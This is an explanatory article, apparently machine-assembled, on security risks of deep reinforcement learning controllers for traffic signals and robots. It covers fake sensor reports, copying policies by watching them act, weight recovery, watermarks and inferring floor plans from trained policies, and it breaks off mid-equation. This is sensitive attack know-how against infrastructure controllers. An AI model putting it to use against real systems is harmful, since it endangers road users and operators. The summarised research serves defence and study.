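# Security risks of deep reinforcement learning controllers: leaked models, inferred data and cyber attacks

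## What is a deep reinforcement learning controller, and where can it be attacked?

A deep reinforcement learning controller is software that runs a physical system with a neural network whose settings are learned by trial and error. Researchers have built such controllers for traffic signals, heating in buildings and the equipment that holds voltage steady on power lines. Most traffic signals still follow a fixed timetable or simple rules that extend a green light while a detector in the road keeps registering cars. A learned controller replaces these handwritten rules with a neural network. Its designers choose the network's inputs, the actions it can take and how to score its performance, and an algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the score.

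Building a controller this way creates security problems that a timetable does not have. Training needs data, some of which may trace people's movements, and the finished network can retain information from that data. Because the rules were never written down, nobody can look up in advance how the network will respond to a false reading. Nearly all the evidence on these problems comes from simulation.

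### A signal with eight lanes and eight phases

For example, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulate a real four-way intersection in Cologne. The signals control eight incoming lanes, two on each approach. Every ten seconds, the controller picks one of eight phases, each a set of green lights that does not send crossing streams of traffic into each other. If the phase changes, three of the ten seconds are yellow. If it stays the same, the green continues.

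The *state* is everything about the junction that affects what happens next, including each vehicle's position and speed, the current signal phase and the readings of the signal's timers. The controller receives only an *observation*, a list of sixteen numbers giving the queue length on each lane and how long the car at the head of each queue has waited. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, treats this gap between state and observation as normal in practice. Much of the security risk comes from this gap, because a false report can change the controller's choice even when the traffic has not changed.

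The *action* is the number of the chosen phase. The *transition dynamics*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, are the probabilities of each next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. They describe how cars arrive, pull away and clear the junction. The designer doesn't need to know these probabilities, because the simulator or the real traffic produces each next state.

After each step a formula, the reward function, produces a *reward*. For the Cologne signal it is

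$$r_t = \frac{W_{t-1} - W_t}{200} + \frac{Q_{t-1} - Q_t}{40},$$

where $W$ is the total head-of-queue waiting time in seconds and $Q$ the total number of queuing vehicles. Suppose that within ten seconds the waiting time falls from 300 to 240 and the queue from 24 cars to 18. The reward is then 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45.

One good step can set up a bad one, so training aims at the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

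$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

Saleh and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99. Each step lasts ten seconds, so a reward 11.5 minutes away counts half as much as an immediate one.

A little algebra shows what this controller is really after. Write $C_t = W_t/200 + Q_t/40$ for the congestion at step $t$. The reward is the drop in $C$, and the return rearranges to

$$G_t = C_{t-1} - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k C_{t+k}.$$

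The first term is already fixed when the controller acts, so a higher return means less total congestion over the minutes ahead. Other designs penalize congestion directly. For example, *CoordLight* (2026), which coordinates many signals, uses minus the sum of the queues on incoming and outgoing lanes as its reward. In both cases the formula defines the controller's goal, and someone who can edit it during training can change that goal without touching the network.

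The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the network itself, a function with weights $\theta$ that turns an observation $o$ into a probability for each action. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the time-ordered record of observations, actions and rewards that results when the policy runs; an hour at this junction gives 360 entries. Training looks for the weights that maximise the average return over trajectories,

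$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[G_0] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the trajectories that the policy produces and $G_0$ is the return counted from the first step.

Two helper functions appear in almost every training method. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the policy $\pi$ stays in charge. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the controller first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. (This $Q$ has nothing to do with queues; the clash of letters is an accident of the field.)

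### How training works, and what data it leaves behind

Value-based training fits a network to the action-value function. The network outputs one number per action, and the controller takes the action with the highest number. After each step, the algorithm compares its estimate $Q(s,a)$ with a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. In the best-known version, the deep Q-network (DQN), a second copy of the network supplies the target. This copy is updated only occasionally, so the target does not shift with every weight adjustment. During training, the algorithm also takes some actions at random to gather data on those it would otherwise not choose. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026)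 describes a signal controller of this kind with 36 actions, each combining one of four phases with lane markings on two approaches.

DQN trains on examples from a *replay buffer*, which stores past steps, each with an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. The algorithm picks random batches from the buffer because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data in their original order. An intruder could read past sensor data from the buffer or, with write access, influence what the network learns.

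Actor-critic training uses a policy, the actor, and an estimate of the value function, the critic. When the return $G$ after an action exceeds the critic's estimate $V$, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar situations, and when the return falls short, less probable. The weights move in the direction of the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\,(G - V)$. The Cologne signal uses a variant called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes to the action probabilities in each update and can therefore use the same batch several times. Each batch holds 1,024 decisions, a little under three hours of simulated traffic. PPO normally discards a batch after use, so an attacker who breaks in halfway through training finds much less data than a replay buffer would contain. Saleh and colleagues freeze the weights after about 100,000 decisions.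 Vehicles then wait 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 under a fixed timetable. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, reports a smaller gain for a simulated PPO controller in Kuwait, with 46% less delay than fixed timing and 34% less than detector-based rules, which is perhaps closer to what a city could expect.

The data an attacker could steal depend on where the controller's training experience comes from. In *online* training, the policy gathers new trajectories as it learns, which for traffic signals nearly always happens in a simulator. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes a setup in which many worker machines run simulated traffic in parallel for a separate learning process. The cars are synthetic, but the demand figures behind them may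 be real, as are the hourly traffic volumes in Alsaqabi's study. In *offline* training, the policy learns from a fixed archive, which has to be stored for as long as it is needed for training. *OffLight* (2024) uses an archive of trajectories from a network of intersections, with every signal's observations and actions at each time step. In *federated* training, several sites keep their own trajectories, train locally and send only weight updates to a server that combines them. The server holds no raw records, though the updates are computed from them. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) list federated training among the privacy measures in their survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning.

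### From the sensor to the lamps

In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a complete control chain from real equipment to test a defence against corrupted readings. Roadside radars send data to a small roadside computer, which passes it over fibre to a server that runs the neural network. The server then sends its choice back to a commercial signal controller. The chain ran for just over nine hours and needed about 38 milliseconds of computing in each one-second cycle. An attacker could target any link in the chain or any earlier step in training.

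An attacker can falsify the controller's sensor data by jamming a detector or, where the controller relies on reports from vehicles, by sending false messages. An attacker can also intercept the data to learn about drivers. Messages from a single car can show where it went, though a count from a fixed roadside sensor reveals little about any one driver.

Sensor readings then accumulate in a log. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance for operators of industrial equipment from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, warns that collecting operational data in one place creates a risk of its own, because attackers can use the data to plan a more precisely targeted disruption. Lei and colleagues identify two more weak points, unencrypted transmission and cloud storage. Someone with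 write access can also add false records to the log, which will affect any policy later trained on it.

The training server holds the reward function, the simulator's model of the local roads and the training code. A competitor could gain from stealing any of these, and an attacker could tamper with them. In its standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out that an attacker needs only control of the source code to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. The danger is greatest when the owner outsources the training.

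Training produces a weight file, which can be very small. The network that picks phases in Cologne has sixteen inputs, two layers of 64 units and eight outputs, a total of 5,768 numbers, or about 23 kilobytes. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The file may also hold information about its training data because, as CISA notes, measurements that would normally be short-lived can persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them. An attacker who can replace the file can substitute a different controller.

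Once deployed, the policy selects signal phases based on its observations, and anyone can see those phases on the signal heads. Ordinary software carries each decision from the neural network to the lamps, and that software has its own faults. In *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, Gao and Liu (2026) examined three signal control programs and found 17 security-relevant flaws. An attacker without a password could trigger four over the network, and anyone with permission to publish detector data could trigger four more. Seven could occur without an attacker. Their effects included conflicting green lights and crossing times too short for pedestrians.

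The Cologne policy controls the actuator, here the lamps, only by choosing among eight conflict-free phases. False data can make it hold the wrong green for too long and keep people waiting, but cannot make it signal two crossing streams to go at once. Conflicting greens would have to come from the layers below the policy. Signal cabinets commonly contain an independent hardware monitor that blocks conflicting greens regardless of the software's commands. Gao and Liu left this hardware out of their tests, so their results do not show whether the conflicting greens would have reached the street. In Li and colleagues' system, the roadside computer also checks phase and timing before it forwards a command.

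### What an attacker can reach, and what the owner wants to protect

Four levels of access recur in the research:

- Knowing the weights, or white-box access. The attacker can calculate exactly how each input number pushes the network towards or away from each phase. NIST's definition is broader and includes knowledge of the training data.
- Sending queries. The attacker submits observations of their own choosing and records what comes back, without seeing inside. This is one form of black-box access, and it is plausible where the policy runs as a network service.
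- Watching actions. The attacker sees which phases the signal shows, perhaps along with some of the traffic, and interferes with nothing.
- Falsifying one sensor. Saleh and colleagues study an attacker who can add up to 20 invented cars per lane to the reports from one approach, but can neither erase real cars nor touch the other three approaches.

What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change are separate, so the levels can combine. An attacker with a stolen weight file may have no way to alter a reading, while one who controls a roadside transmitter may know nothing about the network. The second kind of attacker is more likely at a junction, but white-box attacks are still worth studying because they show how bad the worst case could be.

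Much of this framework goes back to *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), written when the subject was about a year old and researchers were testing several of the attacks on Atari games. Behzadan and Munir listed five places to attack: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience and the actuator. Seven years later, Wu and colleagues give a similar list: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Behzadan and Munir also separated security from safety. A policy may provably avoid collisions under normal conditions and still cause one when somebody deliberately feeds it false input.

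The three security goals come from general computer security. *Confidentiality* means that the reward function, the training method and the policy stay secret. *Integrity* means that the controller learns and carries out the policy its designer intended. *Availability* means that it can train and act when needed. This definition of confidentiality covers the owner's secrets but not the people whose journeys are in the data. NIST uses "privacy" for both, which suits traffic and energy data better. Integrity and availability are also harder to separate for a traffic signal than for a computer. If a signal gives green to the wrong approach for half an hour, it is still operating, but the effect on drivers on the other approaches is much the same as if it had failed.

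### Why a controller is not a classifier

Much of what researchers know about attacking neural networks comes from classifiers, programs that sort images or emails into categories. Unlike the inputs to a signal controller, each image or email is independent of the others and has a correct answer.

The records in the training data are correlated in time. A driver who waits forty seconds at the head of a queue affects about four observations in a row, and the queue at one step is a good predictor of the queue at the next. Testing whether a particular record was in the training data therefore usually means testing for a stretch of a trajectory, and deleting one row from the log does little to remove a driver's data.

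A traffic signal controller's choices also have no correct labels. An image classifier is wrong if it calls a cat a dog, but nobody can label a single signal phase as wrong when the controller chooses it. The effects of a poor choice emerge over the following minutes, so researchers have to compare whole runs with and without the attack. Saleh and colleagues repeat their runs over eight random variations of the traffic. Attacks are also harder to detect. For classifiers, the usual way to catch poisoned training data is to look for a shift in its distribution. Behzadan and Munir observe that a reinforcement learner's own exploration shifts the distribution all the time, and that many trained policies keep some randomness in their actions, which makes a manipulated action hard to tell from a normal one.

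The largest difference is that each action changes the controller's later inputs. A false report of a long queue on the northern approach gives that approach a green light it does not need. Meanwhile, real cars collect on the other three, and the controller starts its next decision from a worse position even if every later report is true. Timing therefore matters more to an attacker than it does with separate images. Behzadan and Munir describe an experiment on five Atari games in which falsifying a quarter of the observations, at well-chosen moments, did as much damage as falsifying all of them. The same feedback can also help the defender, because once the false reports stop, the observations include the queues that built up, and an intact policy can begin to clear them.

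## Can a controller be copied by watching it act?

The simplest way to copy a learned controller is to steal its weight file. The file gives the thief the exact policy, with no imitation error, and white-box access to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)*, list the direct routes as leaks, insiders and other unauthorized access. They study software that assigns tasks to language-model agents, but the same methods work on any weight file. To make use of the network's choices, the thief also needs some context, such as which of a traffic signal's inputs belongs to which lane and how the owner scaled the numbers.

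An attacker who cannot get the model file can record what the controller senses and does, then train an imitation on the recording. This is called model extraction, and its difficulty depends a lot on the system. A camera over the Cologne junction could record both the queues and the traffic lights, capturing 360 decisions an hour. A heating controller is harder to copy this way because it reads temperatures inside a building, which an attacker can't see from the street.

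### Copying from behaviour

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, set two standards for a copy. Take a run of $T$ steps through the states $s_1, \dots, s_T$, and write $a_i^*$ for the original's action at step $i$ and $a_i$ for the copy's. *Accuracy extraction* requires a similar total reward:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i)\right]\right| \le \delta.$$

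*Fidelity extraction* requires similar actions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\big(\{a_1^*, \dots, a_T^*\}, \{a_1, \dots, a_T\}\big)\right] \le \xi.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two policies' action distributions, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the tolerances. A copy can meet the first standard and fail the second. For example, two signal controllers might keep delays equally low while serving the approaches in different orders. Such a copy would be good enough for a rival, but not for a saboteur who wants to predict the next phase.

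Chen and colleagues aim for both. Their attacker can run the controller in its normal environment and see each state and the action that follows, but not the probabilities behind the action. The attacker knows nothing about the network or its training, but needs an environment to practise in, such as a decent simulation of the junction for a traffic signal.

The attacker first works out which training algorithm the owner used, because an imitation trained with a different one rarely reached the original's reward. Chen and colleagues trained 250 shadow models for each task, 50 with each of five algorithms: DQN, PPO and three other actor-critic methods. They recorded 50 action sequences from each model and used them to train a recurrent neural network to identify the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. This type of network reads a sequence one item at a time and retains information about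 earlier items.

Chen and colleagues tried this on Cart-Pole, a standard beginner's task in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, against 20% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 54% for one of the actor-critic methods to 99% for PPO. It did better on the video game Pong, where the controller has six actions instead of two. The Cart-Pole average may be slightly too high, because they split the sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from one model could land in both. When they tested the classifier on models with altered settings or an extra layer, the average fell to between 71.6% and 80%.

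The attacker then trains the copy by generative adversarial imitation learning. The copy runs in the environment and produces trajectories. A second network, the discriminator, takes sequences of states and actions and estimates whether they came from the original or the copy. The copy earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behavior for the original's, while the discriminator is trained to tell the two apart. Training alternates between the two networks. If the finished copy still scores below the original, the attacker starts again.

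Chen and colleagues report 100% performance accuracy and 97% fidelity "for various tasks and algorithms", but they tested the copying step only on Cart-Pole. The 100% means that a copy matched the original's reward. In their PPO example, the first attempt failed and the second succeeded. The 97% is the share of states at which a PPO copy's action probabilities were very close to the original's, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence below 0.05 (zero means identical). To estimate the divergence, they fed both networks the same states and drew 100 actions from each. Someone watching a traffic signal couldn't repeat that check, because the signal shows only one action per state and the same state seldom recurs.

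The result is more convincing because a fresh model trained with the same algorithm diverged far more from the original than the copy did. The copy had therefore learned the original's particular behavior as well as how to balance a pole. Guessing the wrong algorithm made the copy worse. When Chen and colleagues used PPO to imitate a policy trained with a different actor-critic method, the copy never reached the original's reward.

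There has been less follow-up research than one might expect, and Wu and colleagues judged in 2025 that extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning remained limited. One advance they describe is Stealthy Imitation, by Zhuang and colleagues, for attackers who can query the controller. The attacker submits observations, trains a copy on the controller's responses, and uses disagreements between the two to steer later queries towards the observations the controller receives in practice.

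### How small copying errors grow

Chen and colleagues also prove that a copy that imitates the original controller well earns a similar reward, but their proof compares the two policies on the same sequence of states. In operation, the sequences diverge after the copy first gives a green light that the original would not have given, and the copy may then face situations that were not in its training data.

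Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the running time. Their result concerns plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded pair of state and action as a separate example, just as an image classifier would. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the copy picks a different action from the original, averaged over the states that the original visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

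$$\text{cost of copy} \le \text{cost of original} + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the intuition behind it. The copy makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. Suppose that it is then lost for good and pays the full cost on each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain, including the current one. The expected extra cost is

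$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1},$$

which never exceeds $T^2\varepsilon$.

A copy that errs once in a thousand decisions has $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Over $T = 100$ steps, about 17 minutes at the Cologne signal, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. The sum is about 4.9, since there is a 9.5% chance of a mistake somewhere in the run and about half of the run is left when it happens. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be 0.1, so getting lost makes the total about fifty times as large for the same error rate. Over an hour, or 360 decisions, the bound rises to 130 and the sum to 58.

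These are worst cases, and the bound is very loose when the controller can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original controller takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 3$, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.3. For traffic control, $u$ is probably small when traffic is light, because the queue from one bad phase soon drains, and larger near capacity.

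However, this second bound measures $\varepsilon$ on the states that the copy itself reaches, and recordings of the original contain little information about those states. An attacker with query access can collect the missing data by running the copy in a simulator, querying the original for its action at each state and adding the answers to the training data. Ross and colleagues devised this procedure, called DAgger, for legitimate imitation learning, and tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. But Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss still grows with $T^2$, whatever query strategy the learner uses.

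More recent theory is more favourable to plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with a standard logarithmic training loss, the copy's shortfall in reward grows only linearly with running time, provided that the original is deterministic and applies one fixed rule throughout, and that the copy's network can represent that rule. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as a share of total reward as the runs got longer. Generative adversarial imitation has the advantage that the copy practises in the environment and experiences the consequences of its mistakes. For methods of this type, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a bound that grows linearly with running time, although it assumes unlimited samples.

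All this applies best to controllers that choose from a short list of actions, as a traffic signal does. A heating valve or a voltage regulator may take any value in a range, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) reports that a copy's errors can then grow exponentially. Changing the learning procedure alone does not avoid this, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which studies two other remedies. A thief could use action chunking, in which the copy commits to several actions at a time. Exploratory data collection is harder for an outsider, because someone has to disturb the original controller's actions during the recording.

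### Recovering the weights and the training settings

*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) describes attacks that aim to recover a controller's weights instead of copying its behaviour. The targets are feedback controllers, which choose an action based on a machine's current state. The attacker knows the reward function and the machine's dynamics well enough to estimate the average return $J(\theta)$ of any set of weights $\theta$ within a known error.

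The attacker can complete the offline phase without observing the target. Training adjusts the weights to increase $J$, so the owner's weights should be at a peak of $J$, where the slope is zero. The attacker lays a grid over all possible weights, estimates the slope at each grid point by changing one weight slightly at a time, and fits a smooth function to the estimates. A constraint solver then lists points where the true slope could be zero, keeping them a minimum distance apart. Each is a candidate for the owner's network.

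In the online phase, the attacker watches the real controller and discards any candidate whose action differs from the observed one by more than a tolerance $\psi$. Sajid and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, at least one remaining candidate stays within $\psi$ of the original in every possible state, including those the attacker never saw. The method needs knowledge of the reward because observations alone could not guarantee this.

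Sajid and colleagues tested the method on two textbook tasks. For an inverted pendulum with an 11-parameter network, the offline phase produced 2,047 candidates, and 150 observations cut these to about four on average. For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, with a network of three layers of 13 neurons, the figures were 9,136 and about six. At the Cologne signal, 150 observations would take 25 minutes. However, the tolerance in the car task was a generous 0.55, given that acceleration in the standard version runs only from −1 to 1.

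The method cannot scale in this form. A grid with $k$ values for each of $l$ weights has $k^l$ points, and the attacker has to estimate the return at every one. With two values per weight, the grid has 2,048 points for the pendulum network. For the Cologne network, which has 5,768 parameters, the number of points is 1,737 digits long. Even the car's network has 235 parameters if two of its three layers are hidden, which would give a 71-digit number of points, so Sajid and colleagues must have sampled the grid far more thinly. They don't report the number of grid points or the running time.

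Larger networks also have many duplicates, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the policy. Thirteen neurons can be arranged in 6.2 billion orders, so a full list of peaks for the car's network should be much longer than 9,136, unless the search region excludes the duplicates. The guarantee also applies only if training ended exactly on a peak, but the Cologne training stopped after about 100,000 decisions.

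In the online phase, by contrast, checking candidates against observations takes little compute for a network of any size. An attacker who knows the reward could train a few dozen policies in a simulator and discard those that don't match recordings of the real controller. The recordings would have to cover varied conditions, because in one of the car runs, a candidate that passed the check matched the original along the whole observed trajectory but exceeded the tolerance elsewhere.

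A more modest aim is to learn how the owner trained the controller. *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-Parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HyperInfer, an attack that infers hyperparameters, the settings an engineer picks before training starts. The attacker generates states designed to make differently trained models respond differently, then infers the settings from the responses. Du and colleagues report accuracy above 90% in cases such as PPO on Cart-Pole. Hyperparameters plausibly leave traces in a controller's behaviour, since changing them also lowered the average accuracy of Chen and colleagues' algorithm classifier.

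Cart-Pole is one of the simplest control tasks, though. The controller reads four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole) and chooses between two actions. The Cologne signal has four times as many inputs and actions, and drivers keep changing the traffic around it. HyperInfer also requires the attacker to choose states and see how the controller responds, which someone who is only watching cannot do.

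### What a copy is worth

A copied traffic policy is probably worth little to a rival. Chen and colleagues estimate that the copying step takes about as many resources as training a new model from scratch, not counting the shadow models. A rival who has a simulator good enough for copying and a way to score the results might as well train their own controller. The copy would also fit only one junction, since the Cologne network expects eight lanes in a fixed order.

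Copying a controller is worthwhile when the original contains something a rival can't easily reproduce, such as months of tuning on real equipment. Robots are a good example. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) treats trained robot policies as a new form of intellectual property that often results from large investment. One walking policy can also serve many robots of the same model.

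A saboteur can use a less accurate copy. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, trained copies of Cart-Pole policies on 1,000 to 5,000 recorded steps. The copies had not learned to balance the pole properly by the end of training, but they were good enough for planning attacks. Behzadan and Hsu looked for small input changes that altered a copy's action, then applied the same changes to the original's input. When the copy of a DQN policy was trained on 5,000 steps, these changes also altered the original's action about 175 times in a 500-step episode. The number fell to 78 with 2,500 steps and to three with 1,000. For a PPO policy, it was 75 with only 1,000 steps.

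Recording five thousand decisions at the Cologne junction would take about 14 hours. But Behzadan and Hsu's attacker had a replica of the environment and an exact view of every state and reward, which a camera does not provide.

The attacker may not need recordings of the target controller. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that surrogates learned from other policies' behaviour also helped in attacks on controllers whose internals the attacker could not see. An owner who keeps all logs secret is therefore still exposed if somebody else publishes recordings of a similar controller. Surrogates help some attacks more than others. In simulated traffic, adding a surrogate to an attack that used fake vehicle reports caused little extra traffic delay.

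### Watermarks and policies that resist copying

Owners who can't prevent copying may want to be able to prove it. The usual tool is a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's behaviour that only the owner knows how to check. Chen and colleagues tested an early kind for reinforcement learning, in which the owner trains the policy to give a secret sequence of actions in five states that never occur in normal operation. They watermarked Cart-Pole policies trained with three algorithms and then copied them. The copies earned the same reward as the originals in the normal task but failed the ownership test, because the imitator was trained only on normal operation and had no chance to learn the secret responses.

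A mark has a better chance of surviving if it is part of everyday behaviour. Amir and colleagues put theirs in the random variation that many robot policies add to their movements. Such a policy computes an average action $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$, then issues

$$a_k = \mu_k + \Sigma_k W_k,$$

where $W_k$ is normally fresh random noise at each step. Amir and colleagues generate $W_k$ from a secret key and concentrate it in a chosen band of frequencies. At any single step the distribution of actions is the same as before, and only the pattern over time carries the mark. An auditor with the key recreates the noise and measures how strongly it correlates with the robot's movements in that frequency band. The correlation largely survives the robot's inertia and friction, so ordinary video can be enough.

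This watermark helps to identify a robot that runs the marked software, the case Amir and colleagues have in mind. It offers less protection against imitation, because a copy trained on recorded actions would learn their average and spread, then add its own noise without the mark. The method also needs random, continuous actions, so it would not suit a DQN signal controller that always picks the highest-scoring phase. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes a similar method, which hides a keyed pattern in the process that generates a robot's actions. The owner checks a suspect service using only its action commands, and uses scores from decoy keys to judge how high a score would arise by chance.

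Zhang and colleagues designed their watermark to carry over into copies. When their routing software finds several agents about equally suited to a task, a secret key decides which one gets it. Someone who trains a copy on the software's decisions also copies these keyed choices. The owner can detect the mark in a suspect system's decision log, even if up to 90% of the entries are missing. A signal controller could use a key in the same way when two phases are almost equally good, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the routing of tasks among agents. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists other watermarks built to withstand extraction, including several for deep neural networks.

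Some defences try to spoil the copy instead. Behzadan and Hsu suggest that a controller choose at random among actions whose expected loss is below a set limit, though they did not test the idea. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train a group of policies that each perform nearly as well as possible but give an observer useless demonstrations when mixed. For example, if one policy steers a robot to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right, an imitator that averages their movements drives straight into it. The protection depends on the observer not knowing which policy is in charge. If the owner switched policies every midnight, for instance, an observer could sort the recordings by date and copy a single policy.

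## What does a trained controller reveal about the place and goals it was trained for?

A policy can also carry information about the environment it was trained in and the goal it was trained for. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who has two of the environment, the goal and the policy can try to work out the third. Ordinary training uses the environment and the goal to find a policy. An attacker who has the policy and knows either the goal or the environment can try to infer the other.

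A trained controller can leak details of its training environment because neural networks sometimes memorize it. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN agent to cross a small grid to a goal square without hitting obstacles. The agent saw the whole grid from above. When they removed all the obstacles inside the grid, the agent still followed its old path, including the detours. It had learned a route for one map instead of learning to avoid the obstacles it saw, so its path across the empty grid showed roughly where the obstacles had been.

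### Reconstructing a floor plan

Pan and colleagues then attacked simulated indoor robots. They generated 20 random floor plans of 7×7 squares and trained a policy on each. The robot sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, and could move to a neighbouring square or stay put. With the goal square known, the other 48 squares can hold walls or free space in 2⁴⁸ ways, about 281 trillion, so the attacker can't try every map. Pan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection:

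1. Generate a set of random maps that obey some rules of building design. All free squares must connect, there must be exactly one goal, and walls must be one square thick.
2. Find the best policy for each map and count the squares where it acts like the target policy.
3. Keep the highest-scoring maps. Fill the remaining places by combining pairs of good maps, taking one stretch of squares from one parent and the rest from the other.
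4. Flip each square of these new maps between wall and free space with a probability of 5%, discard any map that breaks the rules, and return to step 2.

They ran the search eight times from different random starts and kept the best-scoring map. For policies trained with a policy gradient method, which choose actions at random with learned probabilities, the map correctly classified 95.83% of squares as wall or free space, with about two of the 49 wrong. For DQN policies, it classified 89.55% correctly, with about five wrong. These results are less impressive when compared with the baseline of generating random maps for a similar time and keeping the best one, which gave 69% and 61%, respectively.

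The attacker in this test knows the reward function, the possible states and actions, the robot's starting positions, the goal square and the building rules, and can query the policy without limit. Pan and colleagues chose these assumptions to study the worst case. The better result also depends on seeing the probability of each action, because two policies counted as matching at a square only if their probabilities differed by less than 0.02. An attacker who sees only the actions would need about 2,500 observations of the same state to estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01.

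The second attack suits an attacker who has a short list of possible environments. Like Chen and colleagues' method for identifying the training algorithm, it uses shadow models, but it compares rewards instead of action sequences. The attacker trains several policies in each environment, runs every policy in all the environments, and records the mean and variance of its total reward in each. A classifier trained on these scores then uses the target policy's scores to predict which environment it was trained in.

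Pan and colleagues tried this on a car-racing simulator with five road surfaces, from very slippery to very rough. They trained 32 driving policies on each surface, used eight of them to train the classifier and tested it on the rest. It picked the right surface 94.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. For three simulated walking robots, with six or nine candidate configurations each, accuracy was between 81% and 89%. The classifier was necessary because a policy's best score did not always identify its training environment. For example, policies trained on a normal road did just as well on rough ones. The method also works only if the true environment is among the candidates, because the classifier always picks one of them.

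### Which obstacles leave a trace

Even a perfect search can't recover parts of a map that never affect the robot's choices. Take a grid of nine squares, with the robot at S, the goal at G and walls at A and B:

```
S  A  G
.  .  .
B  .  .
```

The robot moves up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches G and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If A were free, the robot could reach G in two moves, for a return of 0.9. The detour takes four moves, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. If a well-trained robot starts by moving down, an observer can therefore infer that there is a wall at A, the only square on the direct route.

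An attacker cannot detect the wall at B this way, even by querying the policy at all six remaining squares. B is a corner farther from the goal than either of its neighbours, so the best routes from the other squares avoid it, and the best moves are the same with or without the wall.

A stolen DQN network could still reveal whether B is a wall, because the network also estimates the value of moves that the robot doesn't choose. One such move is down from the square below S. If B is a wall, the robot stays where it is, three moves from the goal, and the estimate should be 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. If B is free, the robot ends up four moves away, and the estimate should be 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. An attacker with the weight file could tell the two cases apart, provided the robot had tried the move often enough during training for the estimate to be accurate.

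### Extracting a simulator from value estimates

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, generalize this trick into a method called P-learning. For a goal $g$, the action values satisfy

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big].$$

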